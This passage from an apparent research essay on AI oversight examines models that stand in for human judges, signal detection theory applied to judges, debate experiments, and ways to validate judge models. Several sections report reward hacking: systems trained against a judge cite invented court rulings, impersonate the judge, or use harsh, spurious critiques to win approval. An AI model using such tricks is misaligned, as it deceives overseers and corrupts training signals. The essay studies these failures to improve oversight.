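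Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, distinguish between predicting someone's next choice from their real past choices and generating a series of choices from scratch. In one task, a player chooses between two slot machines, and halfway through 100 rounds the better machine becomes the worse one. A model that always predicts "the same as last time" would be wrong only once about a player who switches once, but it would never switch if it played by itself. Centaur predicted choices in this task better than Llama did, but when it generated its own, it adapted more weakly than the simulated learner used for comparison, and in some runs not at all. In another task, Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur's own choices resembled people's, but Namazova and colleagues found that they differed substantially.

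To predict what a rater would conclude after an hour of deliberation, a model might simulate the hour step by step, but a small error about what the rater reads first could change everything that follows. Predicting the conclusion directly avoids this problem but reveals less about how the rater would get there.

Other critics object to calling Centaur a model of the mind. According to Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, Binz and colleagues presented it as a step towards a unified theory of cognition, but toned down some of their claims when Nature published the work in 2025. Pirolli calls it a model of behaviour without cognition. Science (2025) reported complaints that Centaur could recall far more digits than people can, and respond faster. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that such models need to be tested with close attention to their training data. Whether a model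 thinks like a rater matters even to a developer who only wants to predict the rater's verdicts, because trained debaters will produce arguments unlike any in the data, and a model that relies on superficial patterns is more likely to fail on these.

### Predicting how individuals respond to a text

Two other projects are closer to judging AI outputs, because people in them responded to text that a model had written.

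The Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, is Google DeepMind's system for finding common ground in a group. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments in which about five people each wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many possible group statements. A second, the personalised reward model, used each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts. The system combined the predicted rankings as if they were votes and showed the group the winners. People then ranked these themselves and criticised the top one, and the system revised it.

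Participants preferred the Habermas Machine's statements to those of trained human mediators 56% of the time. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that the simulated election contributed most to people's endorsement of the statements. The reward model was fairly small and old, but it predicted people's preferences better than a large, recent model without special training, because its designers had trained it on people's actual rankings. A written opinion averaging 65 words was evidently enough to predict something useful about how its writer would respond to a new text.

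The predictions were imperfect, and Tessler and colleagues warn that they may be less accurate for people who express themselves less clearly or who differ from those in the training data. The simulated election would then underrepresent those people's views. Tessler and colleagues suggest letting participants see and correct the predictions, and asking a clarifying question when the model is unsure.

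DeliberationBank contains 3,000 opinions on ten questions about technology and public policy, along with AI-written summaries of them. For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), researchers asked 4,500 other people to write their own opinion and then rate a summary on four qualities, including whether it represented their view and whether it was neutral. They trained a small language model, DeliberationJudge, to predict these ratings from the question, the person's opinion and the summary. Its predictions had a rank correlation of about 0.48 with people's ratings on the test set. The correlation was about 0.20 for the next best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had not been trained to predict the ratings.

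DeliberationJudge had some advantages in this comparison. Six people rated each summary and the researchers divided the ratings at random, so nearly every summary in the test also appeared in the training data with other people's ratings. The test also used the same ten questions as the training data. Each combination of opinion and summary had only one rater, so it is difficult to know how much better any model could do. The paper reports a rank correlation of 0.70 between people and DeliberationJudge when they ranked five language models by the quality of their summaries, but a random ordering of five models would agree at least that well about one time in nine.

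The dataset contains no discussion, despite its name. People gave their opinions alone and rated a summary once, so DeliberationJudge predicts first reactions. The Habermas Machine's reward model also learned from rankings people gave immediately, although some had already written a critique. Tessler and colleagues recorded people's positions before and after each session, which is closer to the design of the 2018 experiment. They used these answers to show that groups became less divided.

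Models of individuals could help a developer assemble a varied jury. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a method in which simulated jurors each represent one real person. It assumes that everybody's preferences are mixtures of a few shared patterns. Person $n$ gives an answer $x$ the score

$$r_n(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{nk}\,v_k(x),$$

where the functions $v_k$ are the same for everyone and the weights $w_{nk}$ are personal, never negative and add up to 1. One function might reward legal detail and another plain language. With four functions, the method has to estimate only three separate numbers per person, which would have suited the 2018 participants with their five answers each.

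It is less clear that personal differences matter much when people judge AI answers. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), adding people's own statements of what they valued to a model based on everyone's ratings lowered its accuracy at predicting rankings by 0.07 percentage points. Using a more flexible model with no personal information raised accuracy by 1.11 points. Personal information was more useful for predicting how generous someone's ratings were than for predicting which answer they preferred. Political opinions may be different, since a person who opposes letting 16-year-olds vote has revealed a lot about which statements they will endorse.

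### Verdicts, reasons and changes of mind

A model could learn to predict a judge's verdict, the reasoning that leads to it, or how an argument changes the judge's mind. Each requires different data and leads the model to copy bias in a different way.

Verdicts need the least: a question, a person and a conclusion, preferably one the person reached slowly. With squared error, the best possible prediction is the average slow judgement,

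$$\hat h^*(q,u)=\mathbb{E}\big[h(q,u,2)\mid q,u\big].$$

The model can therefore be more consistent than the person it imitates, but it copies that person's systematic errors. Training on slow judgements removes only the biases that slow thinking removes, and fast judgements in the training data can bring some of those biases back if there are too few slow judgements to correct them.

To learn how people reason, a model needs records of what they did before reaching a verdict, such as the pages they opened and the notes they made. Evans and colleagues recommended collecting such records. A developer can then inspect the model's reasoning steps and sometimes repair them. For example, if a model of a rater searches only for cases that support its first impression, the developer can make it search for opposing cases too and see whether the verdict changes. This works only for biases that appear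 in the record, and people's stated reasons may omit them.

Training a model to predict changes of mind requires data on the judge's belief before an argument, the argument itself and the belief afterwards, as well as a comparison group that heard a different argument or none. Accuracy is a misleading measure when most people keep their original answer. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, 69 of the 92 people who read debates did so, so a model that always predicted "no change" would have been right 75% of the time without learning anything about persuasion. In the experiment with group chats, it would have been right 90% of the time. Researchers should therefore check how well a model identifies who changes their mind and in which direction.

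A model that passed this test would be especially useful because developers could show it hundreds of arguments and check whether its verdict settles or depends on which argument came last. But a faithful copy would be as susceptible to padding and jargon as the person it simulates. A debater could also practise against it repeatedly, then use only the most effective tricks on a person.

### Modelling a judge's errors

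A biased judge can still be informative if developers know what the biases are. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed in the 1940s and 1950s, offers a simple way to describe them. It assumes that a judge gets an impression of how flawed an answer seems and rejects the answer if this impression passes some threshold. Let $H$ be the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects and $F$ the share of right answers that the judge rejects. Then

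$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(H)+z(F)\big],$$

where $z$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Sensitivity, $d'$, measures how different wrong and right answers look to the judge. The criterion, $c$, measures how much evidence the judge wants before rejecting, and a negative value means that the judge rejects readily.

| | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | $d'$ | $c$ |
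|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 60% | 20% | 1.09 | 0.29 |
| Ben | 80% | 40% | 1.09 | −0.29 |
| Carla | 40% | 40% | 0 | 0.25 |

If half of an AI's answers are wrong, Anna and Ben each judge the answers correctly 70% of the time. They are equally good at seeing flaws, but Ben is more suspicious. If the AI improves until only 5% of its answers are wrong, Anna will be right 79% of the time and Ben 61%, although neither has changed how they judge.

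A developer who knows these rates can correct for them. Suppose a quarter of the AI's answers are wrong. An answer that Anna rejects then has a 50% chance of being wrong, and one she approves has a 14% chance. For Ben, the chances are 40% and 10%. Training could use these probabilities instead of the raw verdicts. Carla's verdicts are no help, because an answer has a 25% chance of being wrong whether she approves or rejects it.

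The distinction also helps to diagnose problems with a protocol. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which applies the theory to AI overseers, considers outputs that come with an elaborate record of their reasoning. The record might make flawed work look sound, which lowers $d'$, or it might give the overseer more to doubt, which moves $c$. A change in accuracy alone doesn't show which of these happened, and the remedy depends on which it was. A developer can adjust for the overseer's suspicion, but needs to provide better evidence if the overseer no longer sees the flaws.

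Correction could work even with a judge who is usually wrong. The housing adviser who gets only 20% of questions about old promises right has a $d'$ of about −1.7 on that topic, assuming the adviser errs equally often on right and wrong answers. Reversing the adviser's verdicts would make them right 80% of the time. In Irving's protocol, Bob has to decide which human answers to overwrite, and a good model of the judge's errors could help him. But someone first has to notice that questions about old promises form a separate group and find the correct answers to a sample of them. The model can then predict errors on similar questions, though it cannot reveal errors in areas where nobody can check the answers independently.

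*Fairness On The Ground* (2021), which uses signal detection theory to study people who label data, points out that the two-number description fails when there are more than two clusters of cases. Oversight is likely to involve more than two, because some wrong answers are obvious and others are persuasive. In the earlier example of a hard tenancy question, the judges approved 80% of correct answers, 10% of obviously wrong ones and 95% of persuasive wrong ones. Their measured $d'$ is about 2.1 before training, when nearly all wrong answers are obvious, which is excellent, but it is −0.8 for the persuasive wrong answers alone.

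Once training has made the persuasive answers common, a judge's approval would be slight evidence that an answer is wrong. A correction that developers fitted before training would still count approval as strong evidence that the answer is right. To keep the correction accurate, developers would have to measure the judges again as the model trains, using questions with known answers and the kinds of mistakes the model makes by then.

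## Testing a model that stands in for the human judge

A judge model that replaces people in training has to keep giving good verdicts while another AI system learns to get favourable verdicts from it. Developers can test it in three ways. An agreement test compares its verdicts with people's, and an accuracy test compares them with ground truth. A pressure test trains another system to get favourable verdicts from the judge model, then checks whether its verdicts are still right.

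A judge model can agree closely with human judges but still be inaccurate and perform badly under pressure. Suppose housing advisers approve or reject 100 answers to tenancy questions and judge 74 of them correctly. A judge model trained on their earlier verdicts agrees with them on 95. In the five disagreements, the advisers are right three times and the model twice. The model therefore judges 73 answers correctly, because it has learned the advisers' mistakes along with their knowledge.

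In one of the disagreements, the answer cited a court ruling that doesn't exist. The advisers looked for the ruling and rejected the answer, while the judge model approved it. Developers now train a language model to win the judge model's approval, and 60 of its next 100 answers cite invented rulings. All 60 are wrong, and the judge model approves every one. If nothing changes for the other 40 answers, these are the results:

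| | Original answers | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge model agrees with advisers | 95% | about 38% |
| Judge model is right | 73% | about 29% |
| Advisers are right | 74% | about 89% |

The original agreement test contained one invented ruling, so this weakness could lower the score by only one point.

### Predicting what experts prefer

When nobody knows the right answer, agreement with careful people may be the only measure available. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) used this measure to test whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored them from 1 to 5. For each question, four researchers read the proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

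The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, a researcher who was strongly confident after the discussion had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. Researchers from outside that discussion favoured the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, did so 60% of the time, and the other models' scores were all within the range of chance. A model that guesses on 92 pairs will usually score between 40% and 60%, so small differences between models mean little.

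The 77% figure applies only to unusually clear cases. When Baig and colleagues compared all the scores for proposals written for the same question, researchers in different discussion pairs agreed 53% of the time before the discussions and 49% afterwards. Agreement reached 68% only among strongly confident judgements made after discussion. The researchers also had only 90 minutes to read 15 proposals on their own and an hour to discuss them. Their scores took more thought than most raters' verdicts but fall well short of considered judgements.

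Some of the benchmark's labels are presumably wrong, in which case even a perfect judge would score below 100%. Suppose the researchers who supplied the labels and those who checked them are each right with probability $a$, and make their mistakes independently. They then agree with probability

$$a^2 + (1-a)^2.$$

Agreement of 77% implies that $a$ is about 87%. A model that always picked the better proposal would score 87%, and Fable 5's score of 60% would mean that it picked the better one about 64% of the time. If the researchers tend to make the same mistakes, the labels are less than 87% accurate, and agreement with them is a weaker measure of a model's judgement.

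Some of the models' errors had little to do with the research. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, although their instructions warned against this. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on pairs written for the same question, but there were only 18 such pairs, so the gain is about three pairs. Models given examples of the researchers' past preferences often relied on crude patterns, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. A judge model trained on records of deliberation could learn similar shortcuts.

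Fable 5's score rose from 48% at its lowest reasoning effort setting to 60% at its highest. No other model improved consistently with more reasoning, so developers can't assume that letting a judge model think longer will bring it closer to experts.

### Does debate help model judges as it helps people?

Carro and colleagues knew the right answers to their technical questions, so they could measure accuracy. Debate raised their human judges' accuracy from 41% to 58%. They also gave the debates to models, in some cases without telling the models what to believe beforehand. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.85% to 90.40% ($p = 0.044$), while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, a drop that could be due to chance ($p = 0.068$).

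A developer who tested debate with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge might therefore have abandoned a protocol that helped people. Testing with GPT-5.2 would have led to the right decision, but GPT-5.2 improved much less than people did. Both models already knew most of the answers, whereas about half the people started with a false belief, so debate had far more human mistakes to correct. Giving models a false initial belief did not solve the problem. Across more than 75,000 model judgements, most versions of the experiment produced no gain comparable to people's. These were general-purpose models, and one trained specifically to predict human verdicts might follow the human pattern more closely.

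Debate could make model judges more accurate even if they don't respond to it as people do. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied when this happens. A strong model wrote a computer program or tried to solve a puzzle from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning with coloured grids. The same model, acting as a critic, then said whether the answer was right and argued for that view, and a weaker model judged the answer. The baseline was open consultancy, which had no critic.

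The researchers measured macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. A judge that approves everything therefore scores badly even if most answers are right.

| Debater and judge | Task | Problems the judge solves alone | Gain from debate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 65% | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 59% | 1.4 |
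| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 52% | −0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 29% | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 12.5% | 14.0 |

The gains of 14 points or more are statistically clear, although the gain for the largest Qwen model was 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In these three pairings, the share of wrong answers that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and judges rejected right answers about as often as before.

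According to Elasky and colleagues, debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic claims. For example, a critic might name an input that makes a program fail. The judge can check this claim by working through the program with that input, but not by summarising the objection. In the two pairings where debate did not help, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked much less once a critic took part.

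Gemini 3 Flash solved only one puzzle in eight by itself but still benefited from debate, so a judge can sometimes check an objection to an answer it could not have produced. Irving and Askell hoped the same would be true of people. A June 2026 update, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, adds mathematics problems and concludes that debate helps once a weak judge passes a capability threshold. This resembles Irving and Askell's conjecture about human judges, but there are too few pairings to tell how sharp the threshold is. The threshold also can't be a single rate of solving problems, since Gemini 3 Flash had the lowest rate of all and still benefited.

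Most of debate's benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and removing the later exchanges made no measurable difference. A developer with no plans to train the debaters could therefore use a single critique instead of a full debate. They could first use problems with known answers to check whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims.

### Judges that become too suspicious

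A judge model's approval threshold can also shift for reasons unrelated to an answer's quality. *Beyond Accuracy*, published in September 2026, had five models check restaurant recommendations. In one task, a user wanted a French restaurant in Nashville with low prices, good food and good service. An assistant recommended either Le Sel, which met all three requirements, or Chateau West, which was too expensive. The models saw excerpts from customer reviews, including a complaint about an $80 meal, and had to accept or reject the recommendation.

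The recommendation came either alone or with a description of how the assistant had reached it. The most detailed description included the claim that the assistant had double-checked the requirement in dispute. On average, judges caught more than 99% of the errors, however detailed the description was.

The judges rejected more of the correct recommendations as the descriptions became more detailed. In the most affected model, the false rejection rate rose from 58% to 96%. If half the recommendations are correct and the model catches every error, its accuracy falls from 71% to 52%. In signal detection terms, the judges could still detect the flaws, but their criterion had moved towards rejection. Across all 4,551 judgements, each increase in detail raised the odds of a false rejection by about 44%. The effect was concentrated in three open-weight models, while Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 hardly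 changed.

The way the researchers displayed the evidence caused some of the false rejections. In half the tests, the excerpts did not name the restaurant they described, and judges mentioned the missing names in about 60% of their false rejections in those tests. Adding the names reduced false rejections sharply but did not eliminate them. Judges could always see the review that exposed each error, so the experiment provides little evidence about how they would handle errors that are harder to see.

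If a model judge gives lower scores to outputs that include an account of the system's work, training a system against that judge would reward it for leaving the account out. Human reviewers need the account to check what the system did. Tests of how often the model judge agrees with human judges would miss this problem if every example gave the same amount of detail about the work.

### What happens when systems train against the judge

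In an early and encouraging experiment, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that judges became 4 percentage points more accurate after models were trained to win debates, in which they argued for answers the experimenters had assigned. Training a single persuader brought no such improvement.

In two experiments from 2026, models wrote solutions to mathematics problems, and a critic argued against each one. Training rewarded the model that wrote the solution when a judge model accepted it, and the critic when the judge rejected it. The judge did not have the correct answers. The results of the two experiments seem to conflict.

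In the experiment by Wells and colleagues, which Kenton and colleagues summarise, the solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. It attacked correct and incorrect solutions alike in harsh, emotional language, which led a weak judge to reject more and more correct solutions.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that a judge model was harder to mislead when a critic took part. The author, which wrote the solutions, and the critic were copies of a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Without a critic, the author learned to add remarks that seemed to come from the judge or an opponent. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such remarks. The judge accepted more and more solutions while fewer were correct. With a critic, the judge's verdicts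 stayed accurate for much longer, and the author's accuracy stayed near its peak.

Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one. Rewarding correct answers directly produced 77.3%. The critic's two-point benefit is small, and the paper acknowledges that its analysis overstates statistical confidence by treating repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. Keeping accuracy near the peak is more useful in practice than raising the peak by two points, because developers without known answers can't tell when accuracy has started to fall and so wouldn't know when to stop training.

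In preliminary runs without a word limit, Kenton and colleagues' critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players, but they acknowledge that a short limit can stop an honest critic from explaining a subtle error.

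The difficulty of the problems may explain more of the difference. Kenton and colleagues point out that the model Wells and colleagues used could solve most of the problems it was given. If only 5% of solutions are wrong, an honest critic can win only 5% of its debates, so it has a lot to gain by learning to attack right answers. It has less to gain if 30% are wrong, because it can win far more often by finding real mistakes. Neither experiment varied difficulty and word limits separately, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

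It may still seem strange that Wells and colleagues' solutions improved while the judge got worse. This can happen because training depends on the difference

$$P(\text{accepted} \mid \text{right}) - P(\text{accepted} \mid \text{wrong}).$$

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right solutions and 40% of wrong ones. A harsh critic reduces these rates to 30% and 10%. The judge now rejects most right solutions, but a right solution is still more likely to be accepted than a wrong one, so the author benefits from being right. If the author instead discovers a trick that gets 95% of wrong solutions accepted, using the trick earns more reward than being right. Elasky and colleagues similarly note that accepting a wrong answer teaches a model that flawed reasoning is fine, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

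Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery propose a related measure, the agent score difference, of how much an oversight protocol favours truth-telling over deception. Developers would need to measure it again after training, since the trained model may have found better ways to deceive. A judge that is good enough for training could also be useless for evaluation. Anyone who measured progress by the verdicts of Wells and colleagues' judge would have wrongly concluded that the solutions were getting worse.

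Kenton and colleagues also weakened their judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The critic then often made up quotations or falsely claimed that the author had misread the problem. Letting the author reply made the judge's verdicts more reliable and the solutions more accurate, but its replies included accusations and words in capital letters. Replies brought no benefit with the stronger judge.

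It is unclear how much the critic's training matters. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary tests, critics that did not train alongside the author did no better than having no critic. However, they also cite work by Gould and colleagues, who selected the most successful of several debate speeches as a simple substitute for training. In that work, adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimising the critic added little. If an untrained critic is enough, developers can avoid much of the risk that the critic will learn to exploit the judge.

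These pressure tests used mathematics, where researchers could check the final answers, and a judge model similar to the model it judged. A person would probably notice an author impersonating the judge, but might fall for something that Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite would not. The results cannot show whether a model that imitates a particular person resists persuasion as that person would.

### Using a few slow judgements as a check

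Developers could validate a judge model with a small number of slow human judgements. They would first choose questions the model has not trained on, preferably from topics entirely new to it. If people spend an hour on each of 200 answers and the judge model agrees with 90% of their verdicts, the margin of error is about four percentage points. A second group should judge some of the same answers independently. If the two groups agree only 80% of the time, it would be unreasonable to expect the model to agree with people 95% of the time.

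The test needs new questions and answers from the system that is training against the judge. In the example of the invented rulings, a sample of 20 answers from the trained system would contain about 12 of them. Rarer tricks require larger samples. If 5% of answers use a trick, developers need to examine 59 to have a 95% chance of seeing it. They could find tricks sooner by checking the answers that the judge model scores highest, but they would still need a random sample to estimate how common the errors are.

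A system can win high approval on new questions without having improved. Kenton and colleagues found that the gap between rewards on training problems and on new ones was smaller when the rewards came from a judge model than when they were based on known answers. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same from question to question, while mathematical skills are more specific. A trick learned on a few problems can therefore win approval on many others.

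### Allowing for the judge's known errors

Slow judgements also show how often the judge model makes each kind of mistake. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, use these error rates to estimate how often a system fails. Let $\theta$ be the share of its answers that are flawed, $T$ the share of flawed answers that the judge flags, and $F$ the share of sound answers that it flags. The share of all answers that it flags is then

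$$p = F + (T-F)\theta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta = \frac{p-F}{T-F}.$$

Suppose people judge 200 answers slowly and find flaws in 40. The judge model flags 24 of these 40 and 8 of the 160 sound answers, so $T$ is 60% and $F$ is 5%. It also flags 16% of another 10,000 answers that nobody has checked. The formula gives an estimated failure rate of 20% for these answers, while a developer who simply counted the flags would report 16%.

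The error rates are uncertain because they come from so few answers. Shen and colleagues therefore choose the values of $\theta$, $T$ and $F$ that make all the data most probable, while keeping $T$ and $F$ within ranges calculated from the human labels. By default, each range is a 75% credible interval, meaning that it has a 75% probability of containing the true rate, given the data and a neutral starting assumption. In this example, $T$ would have to lie between about 51% and 68%. Putting those two values into the simple formula gives failure rates of about 24% and 17%.

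Restricting the ranges can introduce some bias if the true rate lies outside them, but it makes the estimate less erratic when human labels are scarce. In the researchers' tests, it reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that did not divide the answers into groups. Grouping answers by the judge's confidence and estimating error rates separately for each group reduced the error by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative.

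This estimate, like a correction based on signal detection theory, goes wrong once training changes the system's mistakes. For example, the share of flawed answers might double from 20% to 40%, while the judge's chance of flagging them falls from 60% to 20% because the new flaws are better hidden. The judge would then flag only 11% of answers. A developer who still used the old error rates would also estimate a failure rate of about 11%, and would think that failures had almost halved when they had doubled.

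Fresh slow judgements would reveal the change. Collecting fifty at each of ten stages of training would take 500 hours at an hour each, which is reasonable for a model that will give millions of verdicts. Some warning signs require no human judgements. When Kenton and colleagues trained an author without a critic, the judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 as its assessments became more superficial. A change like this could prompt an extra round of checks but could not replace them, since a judge's long responses can also be wrong.

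### When the slow judgements are wrong

These checks compare the judge model with people's slow judgements, which may themselves be wrong. Shen and colleagues' method treats the human label as correct. If wrong answers about old spoken promises make up 10% of a system's output, and both the advisers and the judge model approve all of them, the estimated failure rate will be about ten percentage points too low. Collecting more slow judgements would make developers more confident in the wrong figure.

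The comparison can lower a judge model's score when the model is right and the human is wrong. In the example at the start of this section, the model was right in two of its five disagreements with the advisers. If developers retrained it until it always agreed with the advisers, its accuracy could not exceed the advisers' 74%.

Developers can partly answer the objection by including cases whose correct verdict they know independently, such as answers with planted errors or disputes that a court has since decided. These would reveal that the advisers are wrong about old promises, but only if somebody thinks to include that topic. Developers could also assume, as in Irving's protocol, that people err on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions. If slow judgements are wrong about at most 5% of the answers in the sample, the share judged flawed is within five percentage points of the true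 share. But Wei Dai's objection to that protocol applies here too, since any particular limit is hard to justify where nobody can check the answers.

Research proposals like those in TASTE are an especially hard case. If somebody carries out a proposal, researchers may learn within a few years whether it was worthwhile. But they usually won't find out what the rejected proposal would have led to, so they won't know whether the experts chose the better one.
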